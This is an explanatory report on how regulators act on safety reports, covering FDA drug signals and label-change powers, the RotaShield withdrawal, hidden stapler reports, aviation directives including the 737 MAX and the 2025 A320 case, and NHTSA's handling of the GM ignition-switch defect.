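Since 2007, the law has required the FDA to publish a quarterly list of the new safety signals it is evaluating. The agency posts each signal before it knows whether the risk is real, so *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a listing does not mean the drug has the risk, and that the FDA is not suggesting patients stop taking it. The FDA keeps each entry up until it finishes its evaluation, then records what action it or the company took.

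The usual response to a real risk is to change the drug's label, the official information for doctors and patients. Before 2007 the FDA could not order a company to change a label. It could only negotiate or threaten to take the drug off the market. In 2000 a trial found more heart attacks among patients on Merck's painkiller Vioxx than among those on an older drug, but the label did not carry the warning until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007.

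FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* sets out how the power to change labels works:

1. The FDA writes to the company about the new safety information.
2. The company has 30 days to propose a new label or explain why it thinks no change is needed.
3. If the two sides disagree, they have 30 days to discuss it, which the FDA can extend.
4. Within 15 days of the end of the discussion, the FDA can order the change.

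According to an FDA (2019) staff manual, a company that ignores the first letter loses its right to the discussion, and the agency may go straight to an order. If the FDA reviews the company's answer quickly and grants no extension, the process takes about two and a half months. Staff have discretion over whether to send the first letter, but after that the response follows a predefined timetable, so a company can't drag out the negotiation as Davis-Besse's owner did with the NRC.

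The FDA's power to require label changes applies to prescription drugs but not to over-the-counter drugs. The agency doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the harm. A side-effect report can count as new safety information, and so can a new analysis of old data. When a risk affects several companies' versions of a drug, the FDA intends to write to all of them on the same day, according to its draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025).

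The FDA rarely has to order a label change. It lists 70 such orders between July 2008 and March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. Many of the 70 went to makers of old generic drugs. In a Federal Register notice, the agency estimated that 36 companies a year would contest a label change, while 351 would post new labels. Most companies seem to comply after the first letter, probably because they know an order can follow.

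The FDA can take stronger measures for more serious risks. It can require a boxed warning, which appears in a black border at the top of the prescribing information. It can restrict how doctors prescribe a drug, for example by making them take training or test patients regularly. It can require the company to run a new study, but only if the agency first concludes that side-effect reports and its own monitoring of health records won't be enough to assess the risk. The FDA can also withdraw approval, but the company is normally entitled to a hearing first. Hearings take time, so when an unsafe drug leaves the market, it is usually because the manufacturer agreed to pull it.

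### How often signals lead to action

Because the FDA publishes its signals, outsiders can check what became of them. Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues did this in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (BMJ, 2022). They found 603 signals listed between 2008 and 2019, or about 48 in a typical year. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 (68.5 percent). It had resolved 93 percent of signals at least three years old, so the agency finishes most evaluations, though not always quickly.

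Of the 413 resolved signals, 322 (78 percent) led to regulatory action. Nearly all of those actions included a label change, and 59 signals led to a public safety announcement. In the other 91 cases, the FDA decided no action was needed.

This rate is high, but it applies only to signals that FDA staff had already judged worth evaluating. The FDA receives millions of reports and lists about 48 signals each year, so the vast majority of reports lead to nothing that outsiders can see.

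The researchers then checked whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions. They found 1,712 publications relevant to the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, 76 of which the agency had resolved. About 70 percent of the publications were case reports or case series, which describe individual patients and can't show whether a side effect is more common among people who take the drug. The researchers found relevant research on 57 of the resolved signals, and at least one study corroborated the FDA's action for 17 of those 57, or about 30 percent.

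They also looked at Sentinel, the FDA's system for analysing insurance claims and other health records. Unlike side-effect reports, these records include people who took a drug and stayed well, so they can be used to estimate how common a side effect is. Sentinel had published relevant assessments of only four of the signals, and none of those assessments supported the agency's action.

These results may mean that the FDA acts early, as it should. If a side effect is very rare, there may never be a study large enough to confirm it. FDA staff also see evidence that outsiders don't, such as full case reports, companies' trial data and the decisions of foreign regulators. The researchers acknowledged both points, according to *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022). And most of the actions were label changes, which leave the drug on the market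 and let doctors decide for themselves.

The less favourable reading is that the agency often acts on weak evidence. Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, told Schneider that few of the actions came with documented evidence beyond case reports. A label change can harm patients by scaring them off a drug that was helping them, and doctors may stop reading labels that list every possible danger. In an editorial on the study, Barbara Mintzes and Colleen Fuller noted that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia put different warnings on the same medicines, which is hard to explain if all four are following the evidence.

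The Sentinel result is weaker evidence against the FDA than it sounds because four assessments are very few. Population data have also generally contributed little to finding new signals. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9 percent of which were based on population data. The low rate of support in published research is more troubling, but a lack of support can mean that no study was published, not that a study found no risk.

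Adding a line to a label before the evidence is in seems reasonable, but not explaining the decision is harder to defend. Ross wants the FDA to publish the evidence behind each decision when it closes a signal, whether or not it takes action. Without that, outsiders can't tell which of the two readings fits a given case.

### The RotaShield vaccine

One early action on limited evidence turned out to be right. On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants who did not get the vaccine. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer, Wyeth, listed the condition on the label, and the committee that advises the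 government on vaccines asked for monitoring.

Reports of vaccine side effects go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Manufacturers must pass on every report they receive. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received four reports of intussusception for all other vaccines combined. It had ten for RotaShield by 2 June 1999 and 15 by 7 July.

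Fifteen cases did not prove anything, because some babies develop intussusception anyway. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that July, estimated how many would have done so by coincidence. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals had admitted 51 babies with the condition per 100,000 infants per year. Parents had brought their babies in for about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect in the week after a dose, if the vaccine was harmless, was therefore:

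1,500,000 × (7 ÷ 365) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15

The comparable number of reports was 11. Taken at face value, there were *fewer* cases than chance alone would produce.

The CDC was worried anyway. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could be much higher than 11. The timing was also suspicious. Coincidental cases should be spread evenly over the weeks after vaccination, but 12 of the 15 babies had fallen ill within a week, and 13 had just had their first dose.

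The agency looked for data that included the number of doses given, so that it could calculate rates. Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, had records of 16,627 doses. Babies there seemed to be 5.7 times as likely to develop intussusception in the week after a dose as babies who had never had the vaccine, but that estimate was based on a single case, and the plausible range was 0.7 to 50 times. Investigators in Minnesota found a similar rate in the week after vaccination. The CDC accepted that none of this was conclusive, but all three sources suggested a higher risk after vaccination.

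Waiting would also do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then. On 16 July 1999, less than 11 months after licensing, the CDC recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until at least November. Wyeth stopped distributing it the same day and withdrew it on 15 October, according to an FDA notice (1999). A week later the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation that babies get the vaccine, and nobody had to issue a legal order at any point.

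Later studies confirmed the danger. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes two large ones, which found that babies were 30 and 37 times as likely to develop the condition three to seven days after their first dose. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 babies who received it. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of babies who had fallen ill before mid-August, up from 15 in early July. Most of the new reports probably came from doctors who had heard the news and remembered an earlier patient. Even with these reports, Iskander and colleagues estimated that about half of cases went unreported, a very low share for such systems.

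RotaShield's link to intussusception was unusually easy to detect, however. The condition is distinctive, it appeared within days of vaccination, and doctors had been watching for it since the trials. An illness that takes years to develop, or that is already common, would be far harder to link to a vaccine.

Acting against the vaccine also had a downside. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States but about 600,000 worldwide. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* noted that the balance of risks and benefits could be different in countries with more of the disease, but the vaccine never came into wide use there. The United States did not license another rotavirus vaccine until 2006, after the new vaccine's manufacturer had run a trial of nearly 70,000 infants, large enough to look for the same side effect.

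### Device reports outside the public database

The FDA had far more reports about surgical staplers than about RotaShield, but for years hardly anyone outside the agency knew. Surgeons use staplers to cut and seal tissue at the same time. If a stapler fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death.

Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, normally within 30 days. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so device reports include near misses. The FDA now gets more than two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Since 1999 it has published them in its MAUDE database, which surgeons, hospitals and engineers use to check a device's record.

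The FDA did not publish all the reports it received. In 1997 it started the alternative summary reporting programme, which let manufacturers ask to send regular summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler attributed the change to the reviewers' workload. About 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and he called the work "mind-numbing". With the summaries in a spreadsheet, they could look for new problems and sudden increases.

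This was a sensible way to triage reports, and the rule for drugs is similar, since known side effects don't need a 15-day report. But drug companies still have to report each one individually later. Device summaries went into an internal database that the public could not see. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, but serious injuries did not.

These risks were not well known to the people using the devices, although the agency defended the programme on the grounds that they were. After a stapler locked up during an operation he was assisting with, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Robert Califf,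 who led the FDA for part of that period, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

The hidden reports became public in stages during 2019. In February, the FDA stopped accepting summaries for staplers. On 7 March, a KFF Health News investigation reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. The next day, the FDA wrote to doctors about staplers. According to RAPS's *FDA flags 41,000 adverse event reports*, the letter covered individual reports from 2011 to early 2018, which included 366 deaths and almost 9,000 serious injuries.

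In May the agency disclosed another 56,000 stapler malfunctions from the summaries, bringing the total from 2011 through 2018 to nearly 110,000, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. Until then the FDA had kept staplers in its lowest risk class, along with bandages and tongue depressors. A panel of its advisers now recommended moving them to a higher class.

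It's difficult to say how much of this the journalists caused. The FDA had already acted on the summaries in February, so it may have been planning to do more. But it had held most of the reports for years without changing the risk class, and it wrote to doctors one day after the story came out. The publicity very likely sped up the FDA's response.

The totals don't show how risky staplers are, because nobody compared them with the number of operations. The trend in public reports was also misleading. Medtronic, a leading manufacturer, reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Most of that increase probably came from the end of its exemption, not from worse staples. A hospital that compared two brands in MAUDE might have preferred the one whose maker had an exemption, because it had fewer public reports.

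In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and revoked the exemptions still held by 13 manufacturers. It had granted 108 exemptions in all. Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, announced this in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He maintained that the summaries had let staff concentrate on new and less understood risks. The agency also released the old data, which ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put at more than six million reports, including over 350,000 about breast implants.

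Under a newer programme, manufacturers of many devices can still send quarterly summaries, but only of malfunctions, and the FDA publishes these summaries. In October 2021, the FDA moved surgical staplers for internal use into a higher risk class. Manufacturers now need the agency's review before they can sell a new one, as RAPS's *FDA reclassifies surgical staplers* reported.

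## Aviation occurrence reports and airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive (AD) sets a deadline for an inspection or repair, after which nobody may fly an aircraft it covers until the work is done. This leaves airlines less freedom than a drug label change leaves doctors, who can still prescribe the drug. Many ADs begin with a report from an airline or manufacturer about a fault that hurt nobody.

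### Who must report, and how fast

US airlines file service difficulty reports with the FAA under 14 CFR 121.703. The rule lists reportable failures, including fires in flight, false fire warnings, several kinds of engine shutdown, loss of brake force, and cracks or corrosion beyond the limit the manufacturer or the agency accepts. An airline must also report any other fault that, in its opinion, has endangered an aircraft or may do so. It must file a report even if some of the facts are missing.

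Under a separate rule, 14 CFR 21.3, manufacturers must tell the FAA about faults that led to specified occurrences, such as an engine failure or interference with the flight controls. They must also report a defect in a product already shipped if they determine that it could cause such an occurrence.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers to report to their employer, which then passes the report to the national authority. The European Commission lists the reportable events in a separate regulation, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*.

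| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 121.703 | Airline to the FAA | 96 hours after the end of the day's reporting period | The airline sends new information as it gets it |
| 14 CFR 21.3 | Manufacturer to the FAA | 24 hours after it determines that a reportable fault occurred | If the product proves unsafe, the manufacturer supplies the data the FAA needs for an AD |
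| Regulation 376/2014 | Employee to employer, then employer to authority | 72 hours for each step | If there is a safety risk, the employer sends a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months |

The 24-hour deadline for manufacturers is less strict than it looks, because it starts only once the company has determined that a reportable problem has occurred. A manufacturer that is still investigating isn't late. The 15-day deadline for drug companies, by contrast, starts when they first receive the information.

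Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a manufacturer doesn't have to report a fault that it determines was caused by improper maintenance or use. This exemption is sensible, but it lets the company judge a question in which it has a stake. The rule also exempts products made abroad, so Airbus reports to EASA instead, within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition.

European rules require the most follow-up after a report. A US airline can meet its reporting duty by describing the fault and the repair, but a European airline must also, within set deadlines, analyse the event and tell the authority what it plans to do about any risk it finds.

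### What counts as a "serious" defect

Airlines send much of their maintenance to independent repair stations, which therefore find many of the defects. Repair stations also have 96 hours to report, but they only have to report a "serious" failure, malfunction or defect, and the FAA's regulation doesn't define "serious". If two stations found the same cracked bracket, one might report it and the other might not, and neither would clearly be breaking the rule.

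The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* says that in 2001 the agency replaced the phrases "serious defect" and "other unairworthy condition" in its rule for repair stations with "failure, malfunction, or defect", to match the wording for airlines. Repair stations still have to report a problem only if it is "serious". The FAA can't simply delete that word, because repair stations routinely fix defective parts and would have to report nearly everything they work on.

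*14 C.F.R. § 145.221* requires repair stations to include in their reports any information needed to determine how serious a problem is. This helps FAA staff judge the reports they get, but not the problems that a repair station decided not to report. The list of problems that airlines must report leaves less to judgment for structural damage, because a mechanic can measure a crack and compare it with the permitted maximum.

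Even the deadline has needed interpretation, because the airline rule doesn't address aircraft that spend weeks in a hangar for scheduled maintenance, when mechanics find defects almost daily. The FAA had to issue guidance on this in 2012, as ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports* explains. The agency had attempted a broader revision in *Service Difficulty Reports* (2000), but postponed it several times and abandoned most of it in 2005.

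### From a report to a directive

FAA engineers screen reports for faults that could affect other aircraft of the same type, then estimate the risk. For airliners they use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. Its core is a multiplication:

expected accidents = number of aircraft × hours flown by each × chance of the fault per hour × chance that the fault causes an accident

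Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fault appears once in a million hours, and one fault in 100 ends in a crash. The fleet would have three faults and 0.03 crashes a year, or about one crash every 33 years. Engineers can estimate deaths by multiplying the crash rate by the number of people on board.

Airlines log their flying hours, so the FAA has a denominator for calculating rates, which the FDA lacks for drugs. Engineers can usually estimate how often a part fails. The last factor is much harder to estimate, especially when it depends on how pilots will react to something they have never seen.

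A Corrective Action Review Board of FAA specialists considers the estimate and the proposed remedy. If an AD is needed, the agency finds, as with the A320, that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share the unsafe condition. It doesn't have to show that the condition has already caused an accident.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed AD, invites comments and then issues a final rule, which can take many months. In an emergency it sends the order straight to owners and operators, who are bound as soon as they receive it. Owners and operators must address the problem, but they can propose a different fix, called an alternative method of compliance, and use it if the agency approves it first.

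EASA follows a similar process and has published guidance on how long a fix can wait. The permitted time falls as the estimated risk of a catastrophe rises:

| Estimated risk per flight hour | Average time to correct the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 flight hours, or about six months |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 flight hours, or about three weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 flight hours, enough to return to base |

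In each row of the table, the risk multiplied by the hours is 0.00015, so an aircraft accumulates the same total risk before its repair whichever row applies. Much like the NRC's bands for core damage, the table gives staff a predefined response once they have estimated the risk, but its usefulness depends on how accurate that estimate is.

The regulator in an aircraft's country of design usually issues the airworthiness directive first, and other regulators adopt it. For the A320, the FAA incorporated EASA's directive by reference instead of writing its own instructions. This saves a lot of time in an emergency, but it also means the first regulator's mistake can spread around the world.

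### NASA's confidential reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

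In 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect occurrence reports and offered limited immunity to the people who sent them. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the programme to NASA, which knew aviation but could not punish anyone. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which several researchers want to copy for AI.

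Pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers can submit reports. NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the sender for more detail. They then remove the sender's name and return the identifying part of the form with a date stamp. The sender keeps this as proof of having reported, and NASA no longer has a record of the sender's identity.

The proof matters because of how the immunity works. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

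- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident;
- it did not reveal a lack of competence or qualification;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The FAA's own rules forbid it to use the NASA report as evidence, so it has to learn of the violation from another source. The exception is reports about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with names attached so that nobody can use the system to escape responsibility for a crash.

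However, NASA can't make anyone fix a problem. It can alert the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport, but the recipient may decide to do nothing. The immunity also skews the report counts, because people have an extra reason to report when they fear a penalty.

The reports can still contain useful warnings. In March 2019 the *Dallas Morning News* found several complaints about the Boeing 737 MAX in NASA's public database. In two of them, pilots described the nose dropping after they engaged the autopilot. The fault that caused the type's two fatal crashes occurred only with the autopilot off, so it was probably not what these pilots experienced. But another captain had complained that the flight manual was inadequate, and he was right, because it did not describe the system responsible for the crashes.

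### The Airbus A320 in 2025

The A320 case is a good example of the mandatory system working quickly. JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the National Transportation Safety Board's records. The board learned of the event the same day and opened an investigation the next.

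JetBlue also filed a service difficulty report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes. Flight recorder data had pointed to one of the two elevator aileron computers, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Mechanics replaced the computer, tested the new one and cleared the aircraft to fly. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) had made these details public by 5 November.

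This report, read by itself, described one faulty computer that JetBlue had already replaced. It took work by the manufacturer and the investigators to discover that the fault was far more widespread. They first ruled out turbulence, because the flight recorder showed that the tail surfaces had moved to push the nose down, and pilot error, because the autopilot had been on throughout. *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes how Thales, which made the computers, examined them in France while US investigators watched. The engineers found no physical damage.

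Airbus concluded that the problem was a recent software version, L104. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Aircraft computers normally catch such errors by comparing several copies of the data or the results of several channels. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a safety engineer suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but he acknowledges that this is a guess. Wise attributes the flipped bit to a cosmic ray from a distant exploded star rather than to the sun.

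The regulators acted before they had an answer. Airbus told airlines on 28 November to reinstall the previous version, L103+, and EASA made this compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect just before midnight on 29 November, 30 days after the flight. Airlines then had to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, though they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA reasoned that a sudden elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure.

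The order also covered A320-family aircraft that didn't have the faulty configuration. Their operators had nothing to repair, but the order barred them from installing that configuration. The FAA's order therefore applied to far more US aircraft than the roughly 550 that might need work. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still needed the change.

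This speed was possible because investigators had detailed recordings, Airbus acted against its own product before anyone forced it to, and airlines could go back to an older version of the software. Doing so took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, though some older ones needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation (2025). The low cost also made it much easier for regulators to be cautious. The FAA put labour at $255 per aircraft, excluding parts and cancelled flights.

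They also judged the event by what could have happened, even though the autopilot recovered within seconds and nobody died. EASA held a two-week public consultation only in April 2026, before it revised the order. US investigators had still not published their final report in August, so the fix was in place at least eight months before the official explanation.

### Air France 447 and the airspeed probes

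An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes facing the oncoming air. If ice blocks them, the computers lose reliable speed readings and the autopilot switches off. This happened to Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The readings returned to normal in about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the wings soon lost lift. The crew never recognised this as a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

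The authorities already knew that pitot probes could ice up. In 2001 France had ordered A330 operators to remove an earlier model after similar trouble, and the Thales probe on Flight 447 was one of the approved replacements. In May 2008 Air France crews began to report losing airspeed readings at cruising altitude. The airline asked Airbus about the cause. Airbus blamed ice crystals, but at first did not think a newer Thales probe would solve the problem.

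Tests in early 2009 suggested that the newer probe would help, and Air France decided to install it across its long-haul Airbus fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the accident, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old probes.

The French authorities had also raised the incidents with EASA. In March 2009 EASA concluded that the incidents did not amount to an unsafe condition, so it did not order airlines to change the probes. It reasoned that pilots could manage the loss of speed readings. They had a procedure for holding a set nose angle and engine power until the readings came back, and every crew so far had landed safely.

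BEA, the French investigator, later examined a sample of the earlier incidents and found that few of the crews had followed the procedure. They had survived anyway, usually because the aircraft stayed stable long enough. The reports therefore seemed to confirm to engineers that pilots could cope, although a closer reading would have cast doubt on that conclusion. BEA listed this failure to learn from incidents among the factors in the accident in its 2012 final report.

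More reports would probably not have changed EASA's decision, because it already knew the incidents were becoming more frequent. It needed to know what the pilots had done when the probes failed. On 31 August 2009, three months after the crash, EASA banned the old Thales probe from A330 and A340 aircraft. The probe was no more likely to freeze than in March, but nobody could still assume that every crew would cope if it did.

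### The 737 MAX between two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, an automatic system that relied on that one sensor, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS.

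The day before, a different crew had experienced the same malfunction in the same aircraft and regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's notes for the mechanics left out important details, including the procedure that had worked. The airline's separate safety report did not lead to an investigation before the next flight.

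The FAA issued an emergency AD on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It warned of a possible "impact with terrain" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) and directed pilots to existing emergency procedures. FlightGlobal notes that the AD did not mention MCAS. The order was legally binding and covered the whole fleet, but it left the dangerous software in place and relied on pilots to overcome it.

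On 3 December FAA engineers completed a TARAM estimate, which is described in the *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority. The engineers projected that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths across the life of the fleet, even with the AD in force. They assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying over about 30 years, and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

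It seems extraordinary that an agency would predict 15 crashes and let the aircraft fly. But the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so what mattered for the decision was the risk over about seven months. A rough calculation shows how small that looked. If the projected crashes are spread evenly, the rate is:

15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001 crashes per aircraft per year

For the 387 aircraft that were in service by March 2019, over seven months, this gives:

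387 × 7/12 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.02 crashes

That is about a 2 percent chance of another accident before the fix. At 3,000 flight hours a year, EASA's table would have allowed well over a year for the repair.

But the result depended on the assumption about pilots. If one crew in ten had failed to respond correctly, rather than one in 100, the chance of a crash in those seven months would have been above 20 percent. The time allowed under the same table would then have been less than two months.

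There was already reason to doubt the assumption. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Neither crew had seen the AD, so the FAA could hope that informed crews would do better. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about this test.

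The estimate also seems not to have reached everyone who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and other officials described the Lion Air crash to two leading lawmakers as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

The FAA defended itself by saying it had followed its normal process. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, who took office after both crashes, said the estimate was meant to help decide how quickly to require a fix. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed the AD was enough in the meantime. Boeing said its own risk analysis had reached a consistent conclusion. That may well be true, but both analyses shared an assumption about pilots, so their agreement doesn't provide much independent support for that assumption.

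On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. As the AD instructed, its crew had switched off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down. But they were flying too fast to correct the nose by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The next day the FAA, the lead regulator, reaffirmed that the 737 MAX was fit to fly. China, Britain, Australia and other countries grounded it anyway. The FAA followed on 13 March, supported by a new TARAM estimate completed the day before.

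The A320's operators could return to an older version of the software, but the 737 MAX had no such version, so the FAA had to choose between trusting the pilots and grounding a new and commercially vital aircraft. It required much less certainty to trust the pilots than to ground the aircraft. Reviewers identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the two accidents, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020, 16 months after it had expected the fix.

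## Two reporting systems at the US road safety regulator

Nuclear power, medicines and aviation differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell how much the design of the reporting rules matters. Cars allow a closer comparison because the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), runs two very different reporting systems. Early warning reporting covers vehicles of all kinds and relies heavily on quarterly totals. The Standing General Order covers automated driving and driver assistance, and requires a separate report on each serious crash within days.

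Both sets of reports go to NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, and the same recall law applies to both. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the vehicles free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to one first. The comparison between the two systems is still imperfect, because early warning staff have far more vehicles to watch and self-driving cars record their own crashes in much more detail.

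### Early warning reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after the tread peeled off Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, many of which rolled over. More than 200 people died in US crashes involving the tyres. Ford had already replaced them in several other countries, but no law required it to tell NHTSA.

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes the data that manufacturers now send NHTSA every quarter. Manufacturers send counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and dealer reports, sorted by vehicle component. NHTSA can't trace a count to a particular car without asking for more information. Manufacturers must also submit individual records of every death or injury claim, along with technical reports on failures from sources other than dealers.

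Analysts run statistical tests on the counts to find models and components that need a closer look. They pass these to screeners, who also read the complaints that drivers send to NHTSA directly. A screener who suspects a defect writes a proposal, and managers decide whether to open an investigation.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In several small cars made by General Motors (GM), including the Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" if the driver's knee knocked the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags, so a driver could lose control and crash without a working air bag.

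NHTSA started receiving information about the defect in 2003. Over the next decade GM sent it about 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. Not all of these concerned the switch, but some described the problem exactly. GM filed them under different categories:

| Date | What GM sent | GM's category |
|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | An employee's knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
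| February 2007 | A service bulletin warned that the key could turn by accident and cut electrical systems | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice switched off several times when the driver's knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| June 2007 | A police report on a fatal Cobalt crash named the ignition switch and air bags | None of the listed components |

A Wisconsin state trooper wrote the police report. The trooper searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving, and concluded that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and kept the air bags from deploying. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report in 2007, and neither noted this finding. One saw from the car's data recorder that the ignition switch had been in the accessory position, but blamed the air bag failure on the long delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators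 had also suggested the switch as a possible cause, but the defects office didn't review their report.

In September 2007 a screener who had noticed that air bags were failing proposed investigating the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November and recorded no reason. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed drivers for not wearing seat belts, and had thought the air bags might not have deployed because the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator had also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.

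NHTSA's head of enforcement, who wasn't at the meeting, wrote that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The office told the screener to keep monitoring the problem. The screener left the agency in 2008, and nobody took over the monitoring.

In 2010 another screener suggested reopening the case because of new complaints. The air bag investigator updated the figures and found the complaint rate was falling, so the screener dropped the idea. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's text-analysis software couldn't read. Staff read only one of 13 later reports that may have described the defect before the recall, and they didn't notice the gap until afterwards.

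The breakthrough came from a lawsuit by the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia. An engineer working for the family compared old and new ignition switches and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. GM told NHTSA about the defect on 7 February 2014. By June 2015 it had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over ignition switches, and its compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims, which eventually rose to 124.

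In May 2014 GM paid $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. The next year it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors said some GM staff knew by about spring 2012 that the switch could disable air bags, nearly two years before the recall. Toyota had recently forfeited $1.2 billion for concealing other defects from NHTSA, according to testimony by the DOT Office of Inspector General. Congress has since raised the maximum for NHTSA's own penalties.

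### What the auditors blamed

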